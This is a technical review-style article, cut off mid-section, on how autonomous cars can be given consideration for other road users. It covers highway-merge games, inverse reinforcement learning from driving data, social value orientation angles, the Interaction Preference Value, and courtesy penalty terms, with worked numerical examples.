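# Teaching autonomous agents to consider others: social preferences, driving demonstrations and the specification of values

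## What it means to specify values for an agent that shares the road

Value specification means stating, in a form a machine can optimise or obey, what an agent should care about. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The autonomous car is a much-studied case because it shares the road with people whose interests differ from its passenger's. A highway merge is a small example of the difficulty this creates. A car on the on-ramp needs a place in the nearest lane before the ramp runs out. A car already in that lane can slow a little to open a gap, or keep its speed and leave the merging car to brake. In their review of the field, *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use the same scene to illustrate courtesy, with the driver on the main road giving way and the merging driver understanding the gesture. Traffic law gives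 little guidance here. They point out that when a driver wants to change lanes in heavy traffic, the law forbids a collision but does not say how the drivers should cooperate or compete over the gaps.

The instruction "drive safely and efficiently" does not determine whether a car should slow down for a merging driver. Slowing down and keeping speed may both be safe, but slowing down is efficient for the merging driver and keeping speed is efficient for the car's passenger. According to Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, work on automated driving has traditionally prioritized safety, efficiency, comfort and energy use, and a designer can score a car on all four while looking only at that car and its passenger. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list more considerations, including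 effects on people in other cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They add that the weight due to each group will vary between manufacturers and between regions with different driving cultures. An omitted item, they write, quoting earlier work, "implicitly expresses indifference". If a car's objective counts its passenger's time but has no term for the merging driver's time, it gives the merging driver's time a weight of zero.

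Even safe driving is hard to specify. Knox and colleagues took nine published objectives for autonomous driving and compared how each would score a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with how it would score staying parked. Seven gave the crash the better score. The researchers then calculated how rarely a car would have to crash for each objective to score driving above staying parked. None required a lower crash rate than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the objectives was written for a racing game, and all of them come from research papers of 2021 or earlier, so the results don't describe cars now in service. But they suggest that a designer who wants safety can easily write an objective that rewards something else.

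### A merge in numbers

Car 1 is merging into car 2's lane. If car 2 yields, it loses 2 units and car 1 loses nothing. If car 2 holds its speed, it loses nothing and car 1 loses 5 units. The units combine delay, discomfort and risk.

| Car 2's choice | Loss to car 1 | Loss to car 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Holds its speed | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If car 2 is purely selfish, its objective contains only its own loss, so it holds and loses 0 rather than 2. The two cars together then lose 5, when they could have lost 2.

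Now let car 2 count car 1's loss as well, multiplied by some weight *w*. Yielding still gives car 2 a loss of 2, while holding now counts as a loss of 5*w*, so it yields whenever *w* is above 0.4. Car 2 can therefore give way even if it values the other driver at less than half of its own passenger. A high weight does not always lead to yielding. If car 1 lost only 1.5 when car 2 held, a car 2 that weighed both parties equally would hold, because the total loss would be smaller. Such a weight is the simplest expression of a social preference, which is the way an agent's choices depend on what others gain or lose, beyond its own gain or loss.

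The table is based on the assumptions that different people's losses can be measured on one scale and that their plain total measures how good an outcome is. Using the plain total means counting everyone equally, which a passenger who paid for the car might dispute. There was no established way to settle such a dispute in 2021, when Knox and colleagues reported that they had found no research on how to measure whether an objective fits the interests of the people it affects.

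### How a machine comes to drive one way or another

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard terms. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of both cars. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as braking. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A *reward function* scores each state or action, with higher scores being better. A cost is a negative reward, so the losses in the table are rewards of −2 and −5.

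In *reinforcement learning* the agent finds a policy by trial and error. Nobody tells it which action is right. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the total it can expect over time:

expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Nothing in this procedure protects what the reward function omits. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the problem extends beyond learning systems to cars built in the conventional way from separate modules, because these also work from an objective that somebody had to design.

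A good reward function is hard to write, so engineers often prefer to give the machine examples of the behaviour they want. *Imitation learning* starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of human behaviour. Its most direct form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to reproduce the human's action in each recorded state. Its weakness is that small errors add up, and the car drifts into situations where it has no recorded action to copy.

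*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) learns from demonstrations indirectly, by inferring the reward function that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must learn from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. Behaviour cloning might learn to turn right at a particular junction and then fail at one the expert never visited. IRL might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful anywhere in the city.

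Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. In the merge, an observer who sees a single yield can infer only that *w* is 0.4 or more, and even that inference depends on the losses being 2 and 5.

A common way out comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people choose better courses of action more often, though not always, and that the probability of a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) grows with the exponential of its reward:

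P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The name refers to entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrations on average, this one is the most spread out, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match them.

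Under the formula, a selfish car 2 yields in about 12 per cent of merges, a car with *w* = 0.4 in half of them, and a car that weighs both parties equally in about 95 per cent. An observer can also use the formula to estimate *w* from behaviour. If drivers in car 2's position yield in 80 per cent of merges, the best-fitting weight is about 0.68. If both losses are doubled, to 4 and 10, the same 80 per cent gives 0.54. The estimate of how much people care therefore depends on how large the analyst assumes the losses to be.

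Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records of over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips withheld from training, their model's most likely route shared on average 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. That is a respectable result for predicting routes, but IRL can only assign weight to the features that somebody has chosen to include, and this model described each road only by its type, speed, number of lanes and turns. None of these features represented how the taxi's driving affected anyone else, so the model could not have learned a social preference from any amount of data.

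### The merge as a game

So far only car 2 has had a decision to make. Real merging drivers can also choose to wait or push in, and what each driver should do depends on what the other does. A *game*, in the mathematical sense, describes such a situation by listing the players, the actions open to each, and what each player gains or loses under every combination of actions. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, describes early models of ramp merging as games in which the merging driver chooses whether to merge or wait and the driver in the lane chooses whether to give way.

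An agent's *best response* is the action that serves it best given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per agent, in which each choice is a best response to the others. If car 1 can also push in, and a collision would cost each driver far more than 5, the game has two Nash equilibria. In one, car 2 holds and car 1 waits, because car 2 has no reason to brake for a waiting car and car 1 has no reason to steer into a car that will not slow. In the other, car 1 merges and car 2 yields, because holding would cause a crash. The total cost is 5 in the first equilibrium and 2 in the second, and both are stable between perfectly selfish drivers.

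Which outcome occurs depends on who commits first, or on what each driver expects of the other. Some researchers handle this by naming one car the leader, which chooses its action knowing that the follower will make its best response. Wang and colleagues find this approach tractable, but note that there is no unique way to choose the leader and that researchers have used different rules for the same driving task. If car 2 leads, it does not give way. If car 1 leads by edging into the lane, a selfish car 2 gives way to protect itself, which looks like courtesy in footage from a roadside camera.

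Dong and colleagues list merging from a ramp among the *social dilemmas* of driving, situations in which each agent's pursuit of its own interest leaves the group worse off. A single merge in which car 2 decides and car 1 waits fits this definition loosely, because the selfish driver in the lane comes out ahead. The dilemma is clearer over a year of driving, if everyone is the merging car half of the time and the car in the lane the other half. If everyone holds, each person loses 2.5 per merge on average; if everyone yields, each loses 1. Yet each driver loses less by holding, whatever the others do. A driver who always holds among people who always yield loses nothing instead of 1, and one who always yields among people who always hold loses 3.5 instead of 2.5.

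### Predicting, choosing and producing consideration

Discussions of considerate driving tend to conflate three questions: how considerate other drivers are, how considerate the autonomous car should be, and how to get the car to behave that way.

Prediction matters most when the autonomous car is car 1. It has to estimate whether the driver in the lane will open a gap, and that estimate is factually right or wrong. Song's own study addresses this kind of prediction for cut-ins, which are lane changes into a gap so small that the car behind must react. It combines IRL with a game between the two drivers, using recordings from German highways. The best versions of the model predicted up to 49 per cent of the cut-ins that occurred, and up to 51 per cent of the cut-ins they predicted took place. For an older model, whose reward function came from assumed physics, 4.4 per cent of the predicted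 cut-ins took place. Learning the reward function from data therefore helped a good deal, although even the version that detected the most cut-ins missed about half of them.

None of this bears on how the autonomous car itself should drive. The reward function of a driver who cuts in helps predict the manoeuvre, but that is no reason to install it in a car. Choosing a weight for car 2 means judging what its passenger owes to a stranger, and forecasting accuracy cannot settle that. Predicting drivers and choosing values are easy to confuse because, as Song notes, engineers use IRL both to predict drivers and to build controllers that drive like them. Anyone who moves a fitted reward function from the predictor into the controller has chosen the car's values, perhaps without noticing.

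Producing the behaviour is another separate task. A designer may choose a weight of 0.6, comfortably above the threshold, and still get a car that holds, because its training included few merges or because it wrongly predicts that car 1 will drop back. Wang and colleagues report that many early systems first predicted where other vehicles would go and then planned around them as if nothing could influence their movements. Cars built this way can become too cautious, even to the point of deadlock. A car that doesn't account for others making room may get stuck at the end of a ramp and delay the cars behind it, however much weight it gives to their interests.

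### Four answers and where they part

Researchers have proposed four broad ways of building consideration into the car.

- Learn it from human driving: infer from demonstrations how much weight people give to one another, for example as a *social value orientation*, an angle that says how an agent weighs its own reward against another's, and give the car a similar weight.
- Define it directly: write into the reward function a penalty for the extra cost that the car's behaviour puts on others, known as a courtesy term.
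- Rely on rules and shared conventions: make it clear to both drivers who goes first, so that less depends on anybody's private weights.
- Train a skilled driver first, largely in simulation, and adjust its manners afterwards.

These approaches can be combined, and their supporters agree on more than the list suggests. They disagree on four questions, all of which arise in the merge. The first is what demonstrations can reveal, since a driver may yield out of kindness, fear of a crash or habit. The second is whether an agent that gets better at its own task gets worse for others, as car 2 would if it learned only to hold its place in the lane more effectively. The third is how to account for the number of cars affected. If four cars behind car 2 each lose 1 when it brakes, yielding causes a total loss of 6 and holding a total loss of 5, so the considerate choice changes even though car 2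 cares about car 1 as much as before. The fourth is whether human driving is the right standard. Wang and colleagues write that autonomous vehicles will need to mimic human driving "or ideally improve upon" it, and an improvement requires some measure of good driving other than what people already do.

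## The view that concern for others should be learned from human driving

Human drivers settle merges and turns by opening gaps, holding their place, edging forward and dropping back, and other drivers usually understand these moves. A designer who needs a weight for car 2 could therefore estimate it from what people in that position do. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a working method in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, and later researchers have mostly built on it or disputed it.

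One reason to learn the weight from driving is that drivers can't state it as a number. A driver might say that she usually lets people in, but she could not say whether she counts a stranger's delay at 0.4 or 0.7 of her own. Other drivers form an impression of her from how her car moves, and Schwarting and colleagues want the autonomous car to do the same.

A car that ignores such cues and waits until the road is clear also causes trouble. In an unprotected left turn, a car turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. In heavy traffic the intersection may never clear, and people get through because an oncoming driver slows down for them. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (Zhao, Sun and Wang, 2023) describes how both cars lose time if the turning car fails to recognise the offer, because each waits for the other.

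Schwarting and colleagues emphasize predictability most. A driver who follows an autonomous car expects it to take the gap that most people would take, and may run into it if it brakes instead. They cite a 2018 analysis of California incidents in which human drivers had rear-ended the autonomous car in 57 per cent of the crashes, and they say that many of these happened because the car did something the human did not anticipate. The figure is weak evidence, because they give no matching figure for crashes between human drivers, who also rear-end each other, and the cars of 2018 are a poor guide to later ones. But the mechanism is plausible, and it leads them to define socially compliant driving as driving that is predictable to others. They conclude that the car must behave as much like a human as possible. That conclusion is open to question, because a vehicle can be predictable without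 driving as most people do, like a school bus that stops at every railway crossing.

### An angle from social psychology

The measure they use predates autonomous cars. Early game theorists generally assumed, for simplicity, that people care only about their own gains, but psychologists found in experiments that people differ a good deal in how much they care about others' gains. They called this difference *social value orientation* (SVO) and measured it by asking people to divide something, usually money, between themselves and another person.

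The *ring measure*, from 1988, places the possible divisions on a circle, with the participant's own gain on the horizontal axis and the other person's gain on the vertical axis. The participant's SVO is the angle at which her choices point on this circle. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the *slider measure*, which researchers across the social sciences now use frequently. According to a software manual by Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019), it consists of 6 or 15 choices in which the participant divides money and the other person has no say. Suppose one option gives 10 to the participant and 2 to the other person, and a second gives 7 to each. If she picks the second, she gives up 3 and the other person gains 5, so she values the other's gain at least 0.6 times as much as her own.

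The angle, written φ, enters a formula for the utility a person tries to maximise:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the person's own reward counts. As the angle grows, weight moves from the person to the other. A negative angle gives the other's reward a negative weight, which means that the person gains from the other's loss. In the merge from the previous section, car 2 loses 2 if it yields, and car 1 loses 5 if car 2 holds its speed. The four standard orientations then give these results:

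| Orientation | Angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | Car 2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | Holds |
| Egoistic (individualistic) | 0° | 1 | 0 | Holds |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | Yields |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | Yields |

Car 2 switches from holding to yielding when φ rises above about 21.8°. Yielding gives it a utility of −2 cos(φ) and holding gives it −5 sin(φ), so yielding is better when 5 sin(φ) is greater than 2 cos(φ), or when tan(φ) is greater than 0.4. This matches the earlier threshold of *w* = 0.4, because tan(φ) is the weight on the other car's reward relative to car 2's own.

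The two forms give slightly different results once choices are probabilistic. At 45° the formula multiplies both drivers' losses by 0.71, which shrinks the difference between yielding and holding. Under the maximum entropy model, a prosocial car 2 therefore yields in about 89 per cent of merges, compared with 95 per cent for a car with *w* = 1. If drivers yield 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting angle is about 37°, equivalent to a weight of 0.75, whereas the earlier form gave 0.68. An angle from one study is therefore not directly comparable with a weight from another, even if both come from the same recordings.

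Schwarting and colleagues report that, across several studies, roughly 50 per cent of people are prosocial and 40 per cent individualistic. They infer that a driver model that includes SVO will be more accurate than one that assumes everyone is selfish. If those shares held on the road, and every driver had exactly the standard angle for their category, about half of all drivers would yield in this merge. But the shares come largely from people dividing sums of money, and they may not hold for drivers at speed, who have other things to think about.

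### From recorded merges to a car that acts

Before the method can weigh car 1's reward against car 2's, it needs reward functions that specify what each driver gains or loses from a given trajectory. Schwarting and colleagues learn these functions with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, using the US Highway 101 recordings from NGSIM, a US government dataset of vehicle trajectories filmed on highways. The functions combine factors such as delay, comfort, progress and the distance between cars.

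The car then estimates the angles of the drivers around it. For each candidate angle, it computes the trajectory that a driver with that angle would choose and compares it with the driver's actual trajectory. The likelihood of the angle falls along a bell curve as the distance between the two trajectories grows. In the merge, car 2 would keep its speed if its angle were 10° and brake if it were 45°. If it starts to brake, the estimate moves towards 45°. Schwarting and colleagues also consider scoring each angle by how close the observed trajectory is to the best one for a driver with that angle.

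Once it has the angles, the car has to find a Nash equilibrium. A computer can do this by updating each car's plan in turn until neither changes, but that may take too many rounds for a moving car. Schwarting and colleagues instead write down the conditions that hold when a driver's plan is the best available (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) and solve them for all the drivers together. The solution is only guaranteed to be the best among similar plans, but it respects the safety constraints. The method does not require one car to be the leader.

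The equilibrium contains a plan for the autonomous car and a prediction for every other car. The autonomous car carries out its plan, observes what the others do, and repeats the procedure.

The method doesn't learn the autonomous car's own angle, which is chosen in a separate step of the published algorithm, "Choose AV SVO". Schwarting and colleagues mention that a user could set the angle, or that it could change with the situation, for instance becoming more competitive during a merge. They also suggest that a prosocial angle may be desirable, because psychologists have found that prosocial people negotiate more fairly and are more likely to volunteer and give to charity. That reason depends on a judgment about good conduct, which no driving dataset contains.

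Someone who favours learning from people can answer that driving data narrow the choice of angle. If most drivers in a given position behave as though their angle were between 10° and 50°, a car set to 40° will not surprise other drivers, but one set to −45° or 90° probably will. The data do not settle whether the human range is also the right one.

### The test on 92 merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested the method's predictions on 92 merges from the highway recordings, in which drivers entered congested traffic from an on-ramp. They compared three versions of the game with a baseline model in which each driver plans alone and treats the other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. They measured the squared distance between predicted and actual positions relative to the baseline.

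| Model | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| No interaction between drivers | 1.000 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game, with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game, with the angle estimated continuously | 0.753 |

They report this as a 25 per cent reduction in error. Because the errors are squared, the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions fell by only about 13 per cent. About 5 of the 25 percentage points come from treating the merge as a game. The rest come from the angle, which cut the squared error of the egoistic game by about a fifth.

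The improvement is real, but adding any parameter that controls how readily a simulated driver brakes would probably have produced some of it. The egoistic model has no such parameter, while the fixed-angle model has one that can differ from merge to merge. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that drivers differ, and that their recent movements help predict their next ones, than that they differ in how much they care about others.

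The continuous estimate can track changes in a driver's behaviour during a single merge. In one example, both drivers appear egoistic at two seconds, and the driver in the lane leaves too small a gap for the other car. At five seconds that driver drops back to widen the gap, and the estimated angle rises towards prosocial. Once the other car has merged, the driver closes the gap again and the estimate returns to egoistic.

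A psychologist might find it odd that a driver's social value orientation could reverse twice within one merge. According to de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, the slider's central premise is that it captures a stable trait, and they followed 495 people for six months to find out how stable it is. Something that reverses twice within one merge can't be the same trait. Research on reciprocity partly reconciles the two findings. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference*, studied how people's preferences over allocations change when they learn about the other person's intentions or past behaviour. A driver may likewise become more considerate towards someone who signals early and less considerate towards someone who barges in. The driver's concern may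 also have stayed the same while only the situation changed. The difference hardly matters for prediction, but a designer who wants to copy the driver's concern for others needs to know which explanation is right.

In the recordings, merging drivers had more competitive estimated angles than drivers already in the lane (P < 0.002). Schwarting and colleagues treat this as something autonomous cars should know, and perhaps imitate when they merge. However, a driver who is running out of ramp may look competitive without being so.

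All of this tests prediction, and the driving policy itself ran only in simulation. In one simulated merge, the autonomous car had to estimate the angle of a driver whose true angle was 80°. The estimate was poor while the two cars were far apart, because a driver's behavior gives no evidence of consideration when there is nobody to be considerate to. It quickly settled near the true value as the autonomous car neared the end of its lane, then drifted away again after the merge. In a simulated left turn, the car waited for two egoistic drivers and then turned in front of an altruistic driver who had slowed down.

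These runs show that the parts work together and that the car acts sensibly if other drivers behave as the model describes. The simulated drivers had an SVO because the researchers gave them one. No people drove alongside the car, so the runs did not test the main argument for building it this way, which was that people would find it easier to predict than a more cautious car.

### A shared reward in place of the other's reward

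Zhao and colleagues adopted the angle but changed the considerations it is used to weigh. SVO requires the analyst to sort every consideration into "mine" or "yours", but some fit neither category, such as avoiding a collision, which benefits both drivers. The merge table avoids this problem by assigning the risk of holding entirely to car 1, even though car 2 would be in the same crash.

Their measure, the *Interaction Preference Value* (IPV), is an angle θ that weighs a driver's individual reward against a group reward:

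utility = cos(θ) × individual reward + sin(θ) × group reward

The individual reward depends on progress along the road and keeping to the proper path. The group reward is higher when the two cars stay farther apart at their closest point and when they reach that point later. At 0° a driver ignores the conflict and leaves the other driver to avoid a crash. At a negative angle, the driver acts to make the conflict worse. The change makes the measure easier to apply, but it now captures willingness to help resolve a conflict more than altruism, since a driver who keeps well clear of others only to protect his own car also gets a high IPV.

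To estimate the angle, Zhao and colleagues simulate virtual drivers with different values of θ, compare their paths with the observed path, and average the values, giving more weight to those whose paths match better. They filmed an intersection in Shanghai for 100 minutes during the afternoon rush and extracted 613 encounters between a left-turning car and an oncoming one. Estimating the IPV reduced the average error of their predictions by 9.0 per cent and the error at the end point by 14.5 per cent, compared with the same model without the estimate. These gains are smaller than the main gain reported for the highway merges, but the two studies measured different errors in different places.

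When turning drivers gave way, they were mildly cooperative (0.19 radians on average, or 11°), and the oncoming drivers, who had priority, were close to selfish (about 1°). When turning drivers went first, they fell into two groups. Some were cooperative (15°) and took a straighter line that kept them away from the oncoming car, while others were competitive (−19°). The competitive turns were not measurably more dangerous, since the time gap between the two cars as they passed did not differ significantly between the groups. This is apparently because drivers turned competitively only when they had more room to start with (3.5 seconds against 2.8), though that difference is suggestive at best (*p* = 0.07).

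Zhao and colleagues then asked whether competitive turns benefit the driver. In simulation, when there was little room, a competitive turn ended in a collision and a cooperative one did not. When there was plenty of room, the competitive turn got the driver across no faster than the cooperative turn and left a smaller gap. People kept making competitive turns even though, by the model's measures, they had no benefit. The researchers' explanation is that a driver who accelerates firmly signals that she will not stop.

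If this explanation is right, it is good evidence for learning from people. A designer who wrote down sensible goals and optimised them would not arrive at the signal, because it slightly reduces safety and brings no direct gain. A car without the signal might then confuse drivers who expect it. But the explanation is still an interpretation, because nobody asked the drivers for their reasons and impatience would produce the same behaviour.

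The researchers also built a planner that follows the human pattern with two simple rules. It competes if the other driver seems clearly cooperative or if it has more than three seconds to spare, and otherwise it cooperates. In simulations with an endless stream of traffic, it accepted more offers of right of way than the four planners they compared it with. One of the four used the same rules but predicted the other car's path separately from its own plan, and it crashed in some runs. A car that copies human assertiveness without anticipating how the other driver will react can therefore be worse than a timid one. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the pattern holds beyond left turns.

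### Estimating while driving, and what to do with the estimate

A similar split between own and shared costs appears in Le and Malikopoulos (2022), in *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Their contribution is a quicker way to find the equilibrium. Let *l*₁ and *l*₂ be the two cars' own costs, which here penalise hard acceleration and driving below the speed limit, and let *l*₁₂ be a shared cost that rises as a collision gets closer. Car 1 wants to minimise *l*₁ cos(φ₁) + *l*₁₂ sin(φ₁), and car 2 the same with its own terms. Le and Malikopoulos combine these into one function:

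*l* = *l*₁ cos(φ₁) sin(φ₂) + *l*₂ sin(φ₁) cos(φ₂) + *l*₁₂ sin(φ₁) sin(φ₂)

The parts of *l* that car 1 can influence equal car 1's own objective multiplied by sin(φ₂). That multiplier is a positive constant, so any change car 1 makes that reduces *l* also reduces its own objective, and the same holds for car 2. The minimum of *l* is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call a game with such a function a *potential game*. The car can solve one minimisation instead of two coupled ones. This method requires both angles to lie strictly between 0° and 90°, so it does not cover the competitive drivers that Schwarting's and Zhao's teams both reported.

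The car estimates the human driver's angle from the last two seconds of movement and adjusts the estimate slightly every tenth of a second. It then sets its own angle to 90° minus the human's, so if the human is at 10°, the car takes 80°. This worked as intended in two simulated merges. The car let an egoistic driver go first, and went ahead when an altruistic driver slowed to a stop. The researchers simulated the driver with a model trained on human merges, altering its weights to make it more or less selfish, and assumed that the car received perfect data without delay.

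This rule takes the human's angle as an input, but people may not respond to it in the same way. Schwarting and colleagues cite findings that people tend to reciprocate, being kinder to those who are kind to them. Le and Malikopoulos's car is most considerate to selfish drivers, and Zhao's planner is similar but milder, becoming competitive when the other driver cooperates. This makes sense for a single merge, because somebody has to go first and two equally polite drivers can get stuck, but over many merges it rewards pushing in. Zhao and colleagues mention the worry that people will gradually learn to bully cars that always cooperate, and people would learn this faster from a car that becomes more considerate when they are selfish than from most other cars.

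*Multi-behavior Learning for Socially Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes using a model of social preference, learned from human driving data, to train policies by reinforcement learning. These policies range from altruistic to competitive. In highway driving experiments, the socially compatible policies had fewer collisions than the baseline, while policies trained without the social component tended to become dangerously competitive. This approach comes closer to the original ambition than a prediction test does, because the preferences affect how the car itself drives. The car's designers still have to choose which of the policies to use.

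### The angle inside a newer predictor

*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) uses the angle without the game, as one input to a *diffusion model*, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible trajectory. First, a Bayesian form of IRL estimates a range of likely angles for a driver from three seconds of the car's movement. The diffusion model then generates trajectories for the car's next five seconds, given its past movement, the estimated angle and the autonomous car's own plan, which the other driver will react to.

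Zhou and colleagues tested the system on NGSIM and on HighD, a set of drone recordings from German highways. On NGSIM the average error was 0.28 metres, against 0.35 for the best of six earlier predictors. By convention, this measure counts only the closest of several sampled trajectories, which makes errors look smaller. On a stricter measure, the error five seconds ahead was 2.85 metres, against 3.33.

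To find out what the estimated angle contributed, they ran the system again with the same angle for every driver:

| Angle given to the predictor | Average error, NGSIM (m) | Average error, HighD (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (egoistic) | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 45° (prosocial) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Estimated for each driver | 0.28 | 0.24 |

As the psychology would suggest, telling drivers apart works best, followed by treating everyone as prosocial, then as selfish, and finally as purely altruistic. The differences are a few centimetres, but they appear on two continents and with a much stronger predictor than the 2019 one.

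The angles deserve less trust than the predictions. In one merge that Zhou and colleagues describe, a driver in the target lane travels at about 7 metres per second, less than half the speed of the merging car, and the estimated angle climbs to about 135°. They read this as strong altruism, but the cosine of 135° is negative, so under the formula this driver would prefer a worse outcome for himself. It is more likely that he was driving in slow traffic. An estimated angle can help a neural network predict where a car will go without measuring the driver's concern for others, and a designer who copied this one into a car's objective would get a car that seeks worse outcomes for itself.

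### Whether one angle is enough

In *SocialDriveGen*, Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to describing drivers by a single angle. They were building a generator of traffic scenarios for testing autonomous cars and needed many kinds of simulated drivers.

Their first objection is that the angle doesn't distinguish recklessness from selfishness. A selfish driver cares a lot about his own safety and little about anyone else's, while a reckless driver cares little about either. Both may refuse to yield, and a model with one angle will give them the same low value. Their second objection is that the formula multiplies sin(φ) by the other driver's entire reward, including whatever that driver is trying to achieve, but drivers usually can't see one another's goals. According to Tian and colleagues, they can therefore only take account of things that everyone wants, such as safety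 and comfort.

Their own formula deals with both:

reward = λ × [cos(φ) × own safety and comfort + sin(φ) × other's safety and comfort] + own goal

The number λ measures how much safety and comfort matter compared with getting where one wants to go. In the merge, suppose that car 2's loss of 2 from yielding is 1 for delay and 1 for hard braking, and that car 1's loss of 5 is 2 for delay and 3 for danger and discomfort. A selfish driver of car 2 with λ = 1 and φ = 0° holds. So does a hurried driver with λ = 0.5 and φ = 45°, who gives both people's safety equal but low weight. If the danger to car 1 doubles from 3 to 6, the selfish driver still holds but the hurried one yields. A model that had assigned both drivers the same low angle after the first merge would mispredict one of them in the second.

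The first objection is valid, but mainly against the way researchers have used the angle. The original formula can represent recklessness in the reward function, because a driver who cares little about danger has a different "own reward" from one who cares more, whatever his angle. But researchers rarely fit a separate reward function to each driver. Zhao and colleagues, for example, assume that all drivers share the same rewards and differ only in the angle, which then has to account for every other difference between them. Tian and colleagues' formula also keeps the angle, supplementing it with λ.

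The second objection is weaker in the situations that matter most here. Everyone can see that a driver on a ramp that ends in a hundred metres wants to get into the next lane, and that a driver waiting with the left indicator on wants to turn left. The objection is more convincing on an open road, where a car might change lanes for many reasons. The choice of formula also affects how considerate people appear to be. With the split above and λ = 1, car 2 yields only if its angle exceeds about 36.9°, compared with 21.8° under the original formula. Giving way therefore counts as evidence of a more generous driver if the analyst assumes that the driver disregarded the other person's hurry.

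Tian and colleagues showed that varying their model's two numbers produces different kinds of traffic. They generated scenarios from real recordings and counted how often the cars came within four seconds of a collision. Competitive drivers did so in 73 per cent of scenarios, egoistic drivers in 67 per cent and prosocial drivers in 64 per cent. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 nearly doubled the drivers' score for reaching their goals. Being able to vary the traffic is useful for creating hard test cases, but they did not fit the model to human drivers. Testing both this model and the single-angle version on the 92 highway merges would show whether the second number improves predictions of human driving.

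## The view that designers should define consideration themselves

Schwarting and colleagues' method estimates how considerate other drivers are, but someone still has to choose the autonomous car's own angle. Another group of researchers thinks designers should decide what consideration means, write it into the objective as a formula, and set its weight openly.

One reason for designers to define consideration themselves is that a reward function learned from drivers reproduces whatever drivers do, including what they do badly. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, warn that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) may model human drivers well without giving a car the right objective. They want designers to be free to make a car more courteous than people are, particularly when it has no passenger and its delay inconveniences nobody much. *Balancing Progress and Safety*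 (2025) lists practical drawbacks of IRL for driving: it needs a lot of good data, generalises poorly, is hard to explain, and may produce a reward function that leads to unexpected behaviour. Anyone can read a written formula and dispute it, so a cyclist who thinks the car gives her too little weight can point to the number.

### A penalty for making someone else worse off

Sun and colleagues begin with an ordinary cost function that covers the car's safety, speed, comfort and distance from its goal. They then add a courtesy term:

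total cost = own cost + λ × courtesy term

courtesy term = the larger of 0 and (human's cost − baseline cost)

The human's cost is what the other driver will lose if the car carries out its plan. The baseline cost is what she would lose in an imagined alternative. The weight λ is zero or greater, and at zero the car is selfish.

The researchers assume that the car has the other driver's cost function, which it needs for planning. They also assume that she makes her best response to whatever the car does, without trying to influence it. For each plan it considers, the car computes her response, the value of her cost function for that response, and how far that value exceeds the baseline. It chooses the plan with the lowest total, carries out the first step, and plans again. In the simulations, it planned one second ahead and replanned every tenth of a second.

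Because the term can't fall below zero, the car is penalised for making the other driver worse off than in the baseline but gains nothing by making her better off. Sun and colleagues defend this with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel a loss from a reference point more strongly than an equal gain, and they take the baseline as that reference point. They also worry that a car that counted the other driver's entire cost would be penalised for problems it had not caused and would become too cautious.

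Neither argument quite supports the formula. Prospect theory gives gains less weight than losses, whereas the formula gives gains no weight. A cost the car can't influence is the same for every plan, so it can't change which plan is best. The floor at zero matters only when some plan would leave the other driver better off than the baseline, and how often that happens depends on the designer's choice of baseline.

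### Worse off than what?

Sun and colleagues consider three baselines.

- The absent-car baseline is what the driver could have done if the autonomous car had not been on the road.
- The helpful-car baseline is what she could have done if the car had acted only to reduce her cost, for instance by braking to let her in or by blocking somebody else.
- The carry-on baseline is what she could have done if the car had simply continued as it was, for instance at the same speed.

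The three definitions often agree. If the other driver only wants to keep her speed and the car is about to cut in front of her, she can keep her speed under all three. They give different results when a human driver is turning right and the autonomous car approaches from her left, going straight. Suppose she loses 2 if the car goes first, and the car loses 1 by yielding.

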